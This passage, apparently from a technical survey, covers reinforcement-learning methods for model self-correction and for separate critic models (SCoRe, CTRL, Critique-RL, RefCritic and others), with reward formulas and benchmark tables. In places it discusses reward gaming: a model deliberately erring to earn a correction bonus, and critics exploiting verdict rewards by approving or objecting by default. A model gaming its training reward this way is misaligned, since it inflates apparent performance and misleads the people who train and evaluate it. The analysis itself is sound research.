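SCoRe always trains with the same bare hint that something might be wrong, so the model may not learn to respond well to an actual objection. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this by running SCoRe, again with α = 10, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Across nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They then gave the trained and untrained models the same first answers and the same counterarguments, written by other models, so that only the decision to keep or change the answer could differ.

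| Model and source of the counterarguments | Untrained | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini-3.8-flash | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Gemini-3.8-flash | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.2% | 44.6% |

Final accuracy hardly changed. Against Gemini's wrong counterarguments, Qwen trained with SCoRe kept a right answer 26.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% before training. This suggests that what the models learned was too narrow to help when somebody disagreed with them. They had never practised on arguments, though, and might still correct themselves better under SCoRe's own instruction.

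Abbasloo and Cheng's alternative, Self-Disagreement, trains on arguments directly. The model answers, argues against its answer even if it is right, judges whether the argument's answer is correct, and then answers again. A right first answer and a right final answer earn 1 each, and a correct judgment earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer, and also for staying wrong when the argument's answer was right. The final answer counts double when the first answer and the argument's answer were both wrong. With a correct judgment, this recovery earns 2.4 in total, the same as being right throughout, so the model gains nothing by getting its first answer wrong on purpose.

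This training raised Qwen's final accuracy against Gemini's counterarguments from 52.3% to 66.4%. The model kept its correct answers 78.0% of the time when given wrong arguments, up from 30.6%. It also became harder to persuade when it was wrong, accepting 73.4% of correct arguments, down from 97.0%.

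## Rewarding a separate critic when the revision succeeds

Methods like SCoRe train the model that writes the draft, so a higher reward may come from better drafts or from mistakes made on purpose. Freezing that model and training only a separate critic rules out both.

Scoring a critique's text directly is difficult because quite different critiques can lead to the same correct revision. The usual solution is a *revision reward*. The actor revises its draft after reading the critique, and the critic's reward depends on how good the revision is.

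### Two early versions

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a 770-million-parameter critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. The critic first learned to imitate critiques of summaries, action plans and alphabetized word lists. People had written the critiques of summaries and plans, and a program had generated those of word lists. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critic for how closely GPT-3's revision resembled a reference answer. The reward measured overlapping words and phrases for summaries and plans, while for word lists it fell with the number of edits needed to reach the correct list.

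GPT-3 initially got 63.7% of the word lists right. Revising with a critic trained only by imitation lowered this to 38.9%, because the artificial errors in the critic's training examples were unlike GPT-3's real ones. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.1%, but replacing its critiques with the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." gave 65.9%, so on this task reinforcement learning did little more than reverse the drop caused by imitation. The trained critic was more useful for action plans, where revisions scored 22.1 for word overlap, compared with 15.8 for the fixed sentence and 40.7 for critiques written by people.

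Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, applied the idea to agents, which work through a task by taking one action after another. After each attempt, a 7-billion-parameter critic read the record of what the agent did, along with its score, and wrote a reflection for the next attempt. The actor was GPT-3 or GPT-4, and the critic's reward was

Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ,

the score of the next attempt minus the score of the last one. The researchers set the actor's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in its choice of words, so that a change in score would mostly reflect what the critic had written.

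In one case, the agent had to name the spin-off of a cartoon series and answered with both the original series and the spin-off. The untrained critic's reflection listed the same steps that had led to the mistake. After training, the critic wrote that the agent should focus on the spin-off.

With one retry, GPT-3 as the actor completed 97.8% of simulated household tasks using the trained critic's reflections and 76.9% using untrained ones. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the success rates were 48% and 42%, and on online shopping tasks there was no gain (34% and 35%). Part of the improvement may come from selection, because Yao and colleagues also used a learned scoring model to pick the best of several reflections. Their critic also had an easier task than most, because its input included how well the attempt had gone and it didn't have to judge that.

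Like r₁ in SCoRe's bonus, Gᵢ is already fixed when the critic writes, so subtracting it doesn't change which reflections rank highest.

### CTRL's objective and its critiques

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach further for programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, CTRL, the critic and the actor both start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changes only the critic. The critic is trained on 18,820 programming problems with tests, but has to work without test results once in use.

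Write z for a problem together with a draft program, c for a critique and y for the revised program. The critic gives each critique a probability Q(c | z), and the actor gives each revision a probability π(y | z, c). The reward R(y) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The value of a critique is then

V(c) = Σ π(y | z, c) × R(y), summed over all possible revisions,

which is the chance that the actor will write a passing program after reading it. Training maximises the average of V(c) over the critiques that the critic writes. Since π is frozen, the only way to raise this average is to make critiques with a high V(c) more likely. Nobody can add up all possible revisions, so CTRL samples one revision per critique and uses its result, 1 or 0, as a rough estimate.

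Each critique has three parts: an analysis of the draft's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". When the critic and actor work over several rounds, they stop at the first "Correct" verdict. The critic is prompted not to provide a direct solution, but the reward has no penalty for leaking the answer. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, so a critique with a wrong verdict is still rewarded if the revision passes.

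### Stage I: writing critiques with hints, then removing the hints

Untrained, Qwen2.5-Coder rarely writes a critique that leads to a fix, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to build on. Stage I gives the critic a better start. Xie and colleagues ran each draft against its tests and turned the outcome into a hint:

| Test outcome | Hint given to the critic |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | The draft is correct, and brief positive feedback is best |
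| All tests fail | The draft is entirely wrong, and the critic should briefly ask for a fresh start |
| Some tests pass | The input of a failing test, with the expected and actual outputs |
| The program crashes | The code and the error message |

The researchers showed the model the hint, told it to write a critique without mentioning it, and discarded critiques that mentioned it anyway. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the model to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the draft alone.

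The hints helped while the model could see them. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the actor solved 7.88% of problems on its first attempt. Critiques written with access to test results raised this to 11.76% without breaking any correct programs. Giving the actor the raw test results raised it only to 8.97%, so explaining the results in writing helped more than the results alone.

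Without hints, the fine-tuned critic reached only 8.36%, the same as the untrained critic. This is probably because the critic wrote the example critiques when it could see which test had failed, so it could object confidently and be right, and fine-tuning then taught it to object the same way without knowing whether anything had failed.

### Stage II: comparing eight critiques of the same draft

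Xie and colleagues first tried Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward from a partly written text. The value network's predictions were unstable. They attribute this to the fact that a critique works or fails as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which part earned the reward. They also argue that the noise in training grows with the number of possible critiques multiplied by the number of possible revisions. This argument is loose at best, because the reward is always 0 or 1, however many texts are possible.

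PPO can work for this task, and both *RL4F* and *Retroformer* used it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later tested versions of *Retroformer* and CTRL on competition mathematics with 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy rose from 36.9% on the first attempt to 44.5% with *Retroformer*'s PPO and 46.1% with CTRL's GRPO.

Xie and colleagues switched to GRPO. For each draft, CTRL samples eight critiques and one revision for each critique. The advantage of critique i is

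Aᵢ = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.

One of the paper's problems can serve as an example. The program must count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft counts the stretches that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts a stretch twice if it meets both. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of this draft and three of the revisions pass:

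| Critique | Revision passes? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the double counting | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| Recommends checking every stretch separately | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| Remarks only that the total looks wrong | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| Points out the double counting, but the actor makes a new mistake | No | 0 | −0.77 |
| Approves the draft | No | 0 | −0.77 |
| Three critiques that object to something harmless | No | 0 | −0.77 each |

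The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so a success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29 and a failure gets −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The actor happened to find the mistake unaided after the vague remark, so the update makes that remark more likely. It also makes one of the two accurate diagnoses less likely. Over many groups this luck should average out if accurate critiques succeed more often than vague ones.

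Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, reduce noise in the reward by sampling eight revisions for each critique and rewarding the share that are correct. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use revision results to select critiques for training. They warn that a revision may be correct for reasons unrelated to the critique, so they also require each critique to be relevant and useful as guidance.

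As in any GRPO group, the rewards teach the critic nothing if all eight revisions pass or all eight fail. Suppose each revision has the same independent chance p of passing. All eight results agree with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸,

which is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.05. The critic therefore gets little practice on the drafts that are hardest to repair.

By contrast, when nearly all the critiques in a group get the same reward, the exception gets a large positive or negative advantage. If a draft is right and one of eight critiques leads the actor to break it, that critique gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. CTRL can therefore teach a critic to stop doing damage even though the reward has no explicit penalty for breaking a correct draft.

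Some later methods drop this lesson. *RefCritic* gives its revision reward only when the draft was wrong and the critic said so, and uses a separate verdict reward to protect correct drafts. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to detect sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral. Under both rules, the critic earns no revision reward when the draft was already right.

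### Fixes and breaks on CodeContests

| Critic, with Qwen2.5-Coder as actor | Fixes | Breaks | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After Stage I | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After Stage II | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| Untrained, five rounds | 3.76% | 2.42% | 9.21% |
| GPT-4o, five rounds | 7.03% | 2.42% | 12.48% |
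| After Stage II, five rounds | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

(Fixes and breaks here are shares of all problems, although the paper describes them as shares of the wrong and right drafts.)

The reinforced critic scored 3.40 points higher than the untrained one. Revisions that fixed more wrong drafts contributed 2.43 points, and revisions that broke fewer right ones contributed 0.97. SCoRe's gain on MATH came almost entirely from breaking fewer right answers, so the critic's result is better evidence that training can teach a model to help with repairs. The effect is small in absolute terms, though. A single critique added about six solved problems per run out of the 165 in the CodeContests test set, averaged over five runs, and about 95% of the wrong drafts were still wrong after revision.

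Stage II mostly repaired the harm from Stage I. The Stage I critic caused the actor to break 38% of its correct drafts, and reinforcement learning in Stage II cut this to 11%. The critic's verdicts hardly improved in Stage II. A score for verdict quality that weights correct and incorrect drafts equally rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in Stage I, but only to 69.1 in Stage II. The critic seems to have learned to write critiques that do less damage to correct programs, without becoming much better at recognising them.

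With CTRL, the pass rate rose to 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, although training had covered only one round. Breaks stayed at 0.85% while fixes nearly doubled. With the untrained critic and GPT-4o, extra rounds increased both breaks and fixes. Some of CTRL's gain may come from giving the actor more attempts, and testing this would require a comparison with unguided retries.

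The gains were smaller on other programming tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems, the pass rate rose from 30.54% to 33.21% with the trained critic and to 32.14% with the untrained one. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, the trained critic raised it from 77.83% to 78.84%. It produced fewer fixes on MBPP+ than the untrained critic (2.43% versus 3.49%) and scored higher only because it caused fewer breaks (1.43% versus 3.49%).

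### How much the revision reward adds

Reinforcement learning contributed less in Xi and colleagues' comparison. With 3-billion-parameter models, a critic trained only by imitation raised mathematics accuracy from 36.9% to 44.2%, and CTRL added another 1.9 points. With 7-billion-parameter models, CTRL reached 53.9%, while repeatedly fine-tuning a critic on its own critiques that had led to correct revisions reached 54.1%. Filtering training examples by whether the revision succeeded can evidently help even without reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues also found that critics trained with the revision reward alone objected too rarely, so they added a reward for correct verdicts.

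*RefCritic* offers a cleaner test of the reward itself. Tang, Xiang and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on verdicts alone, then continued training two copies of it, one with the verdict reward only and one with the revision reward added. They measured the actor's accuracy after revision:

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
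| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

On the three sets of competition mathematics problems, the revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points compared with the same amount of extra training on verdicts. With a stronger base model, whose first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 49%, the reward raised the result on that set from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the results on the other two.

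### Larger revisions

A critic could also earn its reward by producing many small, safe edits, so Xie and colleagues measured how much of each program the actor changed. They standardized the variable names in both versions so that renaming a variable would not count as a change, then aligned the two texts and calculated the proportion of matching characters, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The revisions' mean similarity to the draft was 0.482 after self-critique and 0.313 after a CTRL critique.

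The actor made larger changes after training, and more of its programs passed, which is good evidence against behaviour collapse. Most of those changes can't have been cosmetic renaming, though the measure still counts a reordered function or a differently written loop as a real change.

A larger revision is not necessarily better. The double-counting program needs only an extra step that subtracts the stretches counted twice. A revision that added this step would keep most of the draft and score high for similarity, while a complete rewrite with a new mistake would score low. A rewrite can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the critique, because the actor is attempting the problem again. CTRL may encourage rewrites, because the Stage I hint for a draft that failed every test recommended asking for a fresh start, and many drafts probably fail every test on problems this hard. An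 average similarity score can't distinguish a redesign that addresses the draft's flaws from a random second attempt.

Programs revised using CTRL's critiques also timed out more often. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of them timed out, compared with 10.54% of the drafts and 8.93% of the programs revised using GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues suggest that CTRL leads to more comprehensive programs, which take longer to run. A program that times out fails, so the slower programs reduced the benefit of CTRL's critiques.

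One of their sample critiques suggests a more specific cause. For the double-counting draft, the critic recommended nested loops that examine every stretch of the string. This makes it easy to get the right count, but the running time grows at least with the square of the string's length, while the draft's grew only in proportion to the length. The critique also wrongly claimed that the draft looked only at unbroken runs of 0s or 1s. The critic would still receive the full revision reward if the slow program passed its tests, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true.

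### Weaker critics and stronger actors

Xie and colleagues also paired their critic with GPT-4o, which had taken no part in its training. These are the pass rates after one critique:

| Critic, with GPT-4o as actor | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
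| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic beat the untrained one by 2.8 points and GPT-4o's self-critique by 2.1. On LiveCodeBench, it did worse than both, trailing the untrained critic by 2.0 points. It led to fewer fixes there (2.14%, compared with 3.93%) and slightly more breaks, and it was still behind after five rounds. Across the three tests, it beat the untrained critic by an average of only 0.7 points.

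Xie and colleagues present these results as evidence that a weaker model can guide a stronger one. Support for this claim comes mainly from CodeContests, the only benchmark where GPT-4o was clearly stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o passed 20.61% of problems there at the first attempt, compared with 7.88% for Qwen2.5-Coder. It led by less than two points on LiveCodeBench, and the two models were level on MBPP+.

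GPT-4o also benefited from the critiques, so the critic learned more than phrases that happen to work only on the actor it was trained with. This doesn't show that the critic could tell which of GPT-4o's programs were wrong or how to repair them. A strong actor may find its own mistake once something prompts it to look again, as the fixed sentence did for GPT-3 on word lists.

Jin and colleagues' results with untrained critics support the same conclusion. They had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticise the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. They then allowed 16 attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Phi-4 solved 77.8% alone and 90.8% with the critiques. It still solved 88.0% when the researchers reused a critique that had turned a correct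 response into a wrong one, wherever such a critique existed. Most of the gain on IFEval therefore didn't depend on having a good critique.

The content of the critiques mattered more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 16 attempts per question, the actor solved 83.8% of the questions without critiques, 90.4% with them and 83.3% with the harmful ones. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic raised an 8-billion-parameter actor's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

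How much a critic helps still depends on its own ability. Before training, Xie and colleagues gave critics of different sizes the test results, which showed whether a program failed and on which input. Even with this information, a 7-billion-parameter critic did not improve the 32-billion-parameter actor's performance on CodeContests, while a 14-billion one increased the number of problems solved by 30% and a 32-billion one by 50%.

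Small critics can learn to guide larger actors without being rewarded for successful revisions. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to spot artificial errors in equations, and its feedback raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 67.1% to 70.6%. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects on coding agents tested on 500 real software issues. GPT-OSS-120B resolved 20.4% of the issues without a critic, 16.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 34.8% with the same critic after training.

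Gandhi and colleagues' critic learned first by imitating Claude Opus 4.6 and then from pairs of its own critiques that Opus had ranked. Its advice therefore came partly from a model stronger than the agents it was guiding, though it helped less than advice from Opus did. Qwen3-32B resolved 8.8% of the issues alone, 14.4% with the small critic and 26.8% with Opus as the critic. When the researchers let Opus give detailed instructions, the rate rose to 40.6%. In a sample of 50 issues under those conditions, 23 of the submitted patches had copied more than 30% of their lines directly from the critic.

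## Rewarding correct verdicts so that the critic neither approves nor objects by default

If most drafts are already right, a critic can get most of the available revision reward by approving every draft. Several groups have therefore added a *verdict reward*, which the critic receives for judging a draft correctly.

### When approval pays

Suppose that a share a of the drafts is right and that the critic can't tell which ones. If it approves them all and the actor leaves approved drafts alone, final accuracy is a. If it objects to them all, the actor fixes each wrong draft with probability p and breaks each right one with probability q, and final accuracy is

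a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p.

Objecting therefore beats approving only if

(1 − a)p > aq.

To raise accuracy, the fix rate p must be more than 3 times the break rate q when 75% of drafts are right, and more than 19 times q when 95% are. Reitich calculated these break-even ratios. Since p can't be more than 1, no fix rate at 95% accuracy can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

In one of Zhang's experiments, Llama-3.1-70B answered 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly and then reconsidered its answers. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. With so few wrong answers to begin with, it needed to correct 45.6% of them to break even. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on these questions.

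The inequality is a simplified model. Critiques vary in quality, so p and q aren't fixed, and actors sometimes change drafts that the critic approved. A critic also usually has some idea whether a particular draft is wrong. If it puts that chance at w, objecting pays when wp > (1 − w)q, which means

w > q / (p + q).

Suppose that after an objection the actor fixes 10% of wrong drafts and breaks 30% of right ones. Objecting then raises the critic's expected reward only if the critic is more than 75% sure the draft is wrong. A critic that is 70% sure does better by approving, so a revision reward can teach the critic to approve by default, even when it suspects a mistake.

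The revision reward also provides only a weak training signal for improving the critic's verdicts. If 75% of drafts are right and the actor can fix 10% of the wrong ones, a critic that approves everything leaves final accuracy at 75%, while one with perfect verdicts raises it to 77.5%. The revision reward would therefore differ by only 2.5 points between the two critics, compared with 25 points for a reward based on correct verdicts.

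### Conservative and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues ran into both kinds of default while developing Critique-RL, a method they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained critics with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three versions of the revision reward. With r₁ = 1 for a right draft and r₂ = 1 for a right revision (0 otherwise), the rewards were

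- final correctness: r₂
- change in correctness: r₂ − r₁
- correction: 1.0 if r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, 0.2 if both are 1, and 0 if r₂ = 0.

The first two rewards made the critics conservative. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected few additional wrong answers because the critics encouraged it to leave its answers alone. The correction reward made the critics aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but still changed right ones to wrong ones.

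The simplified model predicts this pattern. The first two rewards should lead to the same behaviour, because r₁ is already fixed when the critic writes. Under the third, a right revision is worth 1.0 if the draft was wrong but 0.2 if the draft was right, so objecting increases the expected reward when (1 − a)p > 0.2aq. At 75% draft accuracy, p must exceed 0.6q, compared with 3q under the other two.

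This weighting matters only with some training algorithms. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.2 and 0 for critiques of the same draft produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Critique-RL uses RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weighting still affects training.

With each of the three rewards, the critic got better during training at judging either right drafts or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

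### Verdicts first, then advice

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. Stage I pays 1 if the verdict matches the truth and 0 otherwise, and a small KL penalty keeps the critic close to the imitation-trained model it started from. The actor's revision plays no part. Stage II then maximises the average of

r₂ + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × KL(Stage I critic ‖ current critic).

The KL term penalises the critic for drifting away from what it learned in Stage I. The verdict reward makes a justified objection worth something even when the actor fails to act on it, and an unjustified one costly even when the actor does no harm. In the simplified model, objecting now pays when

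w > (q + β₁) / (p + q + 2β₁).

For the actor that fixes 10% and breaks 30%, the required confidence drops from 75% to 62.5% if β₁ is 0.2, and to 54.5% if it is 0.9. (Xi and colleagues give the first value in their main text and the second in an appendix.)

Before training the critic, the researchers fine-tuned the actor on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions so that it would follow critiques faithfully, and then froze it. They compared all the critics fairly by using the same actor, but its adherence to critiques was largely a result of this fine-tuning. An actor that doesn't act on objections might benefit less. An actor trained to follow critiques also follows bad ones. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, critiques from the imitation-trained critic lowered the 3-billion-parameter actor's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%.

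On the MATH competition problems, the results were:

| Critic | Final accuracy, 3B models | Verdict accuracy, 3B | Final accuracy, 7B models | Verdict accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| *Retroformer*'s recipe | 44.5% | 65.1% | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| CTRL's recipe | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

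The 3-billion-parameter actor got 63.1% of these problems wrong on its first attempt, so a critic that objected to every draft would have reached 63.1% verdict accuracy. The critic trained with CTRL's recipe beat that by only 6 points, while Critique-RL's beat it by nearly 20.

Critique-RL's verdict accuracy was about 13.5 points higher than that of CTRL's recipe at both model sizes, but its final accuracy was only 2.5 points higher with the smaller models and 4.5 points higher with the larger ones. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 5.3 and 6.4 points higher, respectively. On AQuA, the 7B lead was 0.8 points, or two questions.

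Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B actor itself with SCoRe, which brought it to 56.5% on MATH. The frozen actor with a trained critic did slightly better, at 58.4%, and the critic can also work with other actors.

### What each stage contributed

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method for the 3B models:

| Version | MATH, final | MATH, verdict | AQuA, final | AQuA, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
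| Full Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| No Stage I | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| No Stage II | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage II without verdict reward or KL term | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Stage II with r₂ − r₁ in place of r₂ | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Stage II with the correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

Training on verdicts alone (no Stage II) gave a final accuracy of 45.9% on MATH, compared with 46.1% for CTRL's recipe, even though its verdicts were 9 points more accurate. Better verdicts were therefore not enough; the critic also had to be trained to give advice that worked. Skipping Stage I lowered accuracy on MATH by only one point, because Stage II also includes the verdict reward.

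The smaller differences may be noise. Replacing r₂ with r₂ − r₁ should make no difference on average, yet it lowered AQuA accuracy by 2.8 points, about as much as removing Stage I did. Repeating both stages improved MATH results by more, raising final accuracy to 51.0% and verdict accuracy to 86.5%.

Another test measured only the quality of the advice. A perfect verifier identified the wrong drafts, so the critics only had to help repair them. Every critic's results improved, and Critique-RL stayed ahead. The Retroformer and CTRL critics had also trained on successful revisions, so Critique-RL's lead suggests that learning to judge drafts improves the advice too, although the methods' different training algorithms could also explain it.

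### Outside the training tasks

Xi and colleagues trained on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA and also tested on two datasets not used in training. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Critique-RL raised the 7B actor's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 85.1% for CTRL's method. On TheoremQA, whose questions require university-level theorems, Critique-RL raised accuracy from 19.4% to 21.4%, compared with 21.1% for CTRL's method.

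Critique-RL also paired the 7B critics with stronger actors. With Qwen2.5-72B as the actor on 500 MATH problems, the Critique-RL critic's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time, but the actor's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, the actor got 21.6% of its first answers right on TheoremQA. Critiques from a critic trained with CTRL's recipe raised this to 29.0%, although the critic's verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time, almost exactly what approving every answer would score. The critic must have failed to flag more than 70% of the wrong answers, so much of the 7.4-point gain probably came from giving the actor a second attempt rather than from finding errors. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, far better than CTRL's but worse than objecting to every answer (78.4%), and its final accuracy was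 only 1.4 points higher than CTRL's.

Summaries have no right answer, so Xi and colleagues replaced the verdict with a quality score and rewarded the critic for matching another model's score. The average error was 2.77 points for an untrained critic and 0.98 for the trained one. The other model rated the summaries 19.69 before revision, 19.94 after revision with the untrained critic, and 20.81 after revision with the trained critic. Since that model also supplied the training reward, these results are weaker evidence than those from mathematics.

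### Defaults in the verdict reward

A critic can score well on a verdict reward without judging the drafts. If 75% of the training drafts are wrong, a critic that always objects gets 75% of the maximum reward. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a critic learned to exploit the reward on data with about this imbalance, and that sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also balances the drafts, and describes giving a larger reward for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of draft as an alternative.

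When a critic checks individual steps or sentences, the training labels are usually skewed towards approval. *TIM-PRM* (2025) gave more weight to examples that contained an error because most of its training labels were "correct". *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), in which 86.86% of sentences were correct, gave the model extra reward for spotting a mistake and penalised it for missing one.

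A critic trained on balanced data can make mostly mistaken objections when it later works with a stronger actor. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong drafts and wrongly objects to 20% of right ones. Its verdict accuracy is 80% on any mix of drafts. But if 95 of 100 drafts are right, it objects to 4 wrong drafts and 19 right ones. These objections improve the final output on average only if the actor fixes the wrong drafts at more than 4.75 times the rate at which it breaks the right ones.

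*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models judging their own answers often failed to recognise right ones, and over repeated rounds they broke more answers than they fixed. Overall verdict accuracy did not reveal the problem, so the researchers separately measured how many wrong answers the models flagged and how many right ones they preserved.

### Three other ways to combine the rewards

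*RefCritic*, the method that Tang and colleagues tested on competition problems, pays the critic

J + λR,

where J is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R is the share of revisions that are right, counted only when the critic flagged a wrong draft. Approving everything therefore earns only the verdict reward, and the training data contain at most one right and one wrong draft per problem, which keeps that default close to 50%.

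The rule makes objecting slightly more attractive than a verdict reward alone would. In the simplified model, objecting has the higher expected reward when the probability w that the draft is wrong exceeds 1/(2 + λp). This threshold is 47.6% if λ is 1 and the actor fixes 10% of wrong drafts. A critic that objects to a correct draft loses the verdict reward, but it gets no further penalty if the actor then breaks the draft.

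Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps, which takes less compute because it requires no revisions, and then with λ = 1 for another 300. Most of the gain came from the verdict reward. The Qwen critic gained 6.2 points over imitation on AIME 2025, and training on verdicts alone for all 900 steps gained 4.6. The verdict reward contributed a smaller share of the gain in Critique-RL, where Stage I added 1.7 points on MATH and Stage II added another 2.7.

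One reason may be that *RefCritic*'s actor revises only the drafts the critic objects to, so a right answer stays unchanged when the critic approves it. The critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (word fragments) during training. This gave the critic room to work through a problem in detail, which could improve its advice even when only the verdict earned a reward.

*ProCrit*, the sarcasm detector, has its critic score each draft 0, 1 or 2 and write feedback. A score of 2 earns +1 if the draft was right and −1 if it was wrong, a score of 0 earns the reverse, and a score of 1 earns nothing. The feedback earns +1 if it turns a wrong answer right, −1 if it turns a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Because a post is either sarcastic or not, this feedback reward equals r₂ − r₁, one of the rewards that made Xi and colleagues' critics conservative, though *ProCrit* presents the zero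 as a way to discourage generic or unnecessary feedback. The separate reward for scores encourages the critic to flag errors that the actor may not fix.

Removing either reward lowered F1 by similar amounts. F1 combines the share of sarcastic posts found with the share of sarcasm labels that are right. On one test set, it fell from 83.1 to 82.2 without the score reward and to 82.6 without the feedback reward. On another, it fell from 80.7 to 79.6 and 79.4, respectively.

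On posts from Reddit, which *ProCrit*'s training did not cover, revision lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%. After revision, the model identified more of the sarcastic posts but also labelled more sincere ones as sarcastic. The drafts were also more accurate on Reddit than on the Twitter test sets (81.0% and 82.5%), which left fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

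Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, set different rewards for different mistakes. Their critic checks systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. It first learns from a verdict reward, using labels from a stronger model that sees the reference answer:

| Draft | Critic answers "correct" | Critic answers "incorrect" | Critic answers "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
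| Wrong | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A false alarm loses the critic more reward than a missed error does. With these rewards, objecting is the best choice only if the critic is more than 68% sure that the draft is wrong. Xiao and colleagues included "unsure" to let the critic abstain when uncertain, but it never has the highest expected reward. At 68%, approving and objecting each earn 0.02 on average, while "unsure" earns −0.1. Xiao and colleagues trained the critic with GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each draft, so the trained critic may not follow the 68% threshold exactly.

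A second stage keeps the verdict reward and adds rewards for saying where the error is, why it is an error and how to fix it. The critic receives these only if its verdict is right, and they depend on how closely its text matches the stronger model's critique, not on whether a revision succeeds. Another language model judged the final answers on two sets of questions:

| Critic | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
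|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 51.6% |
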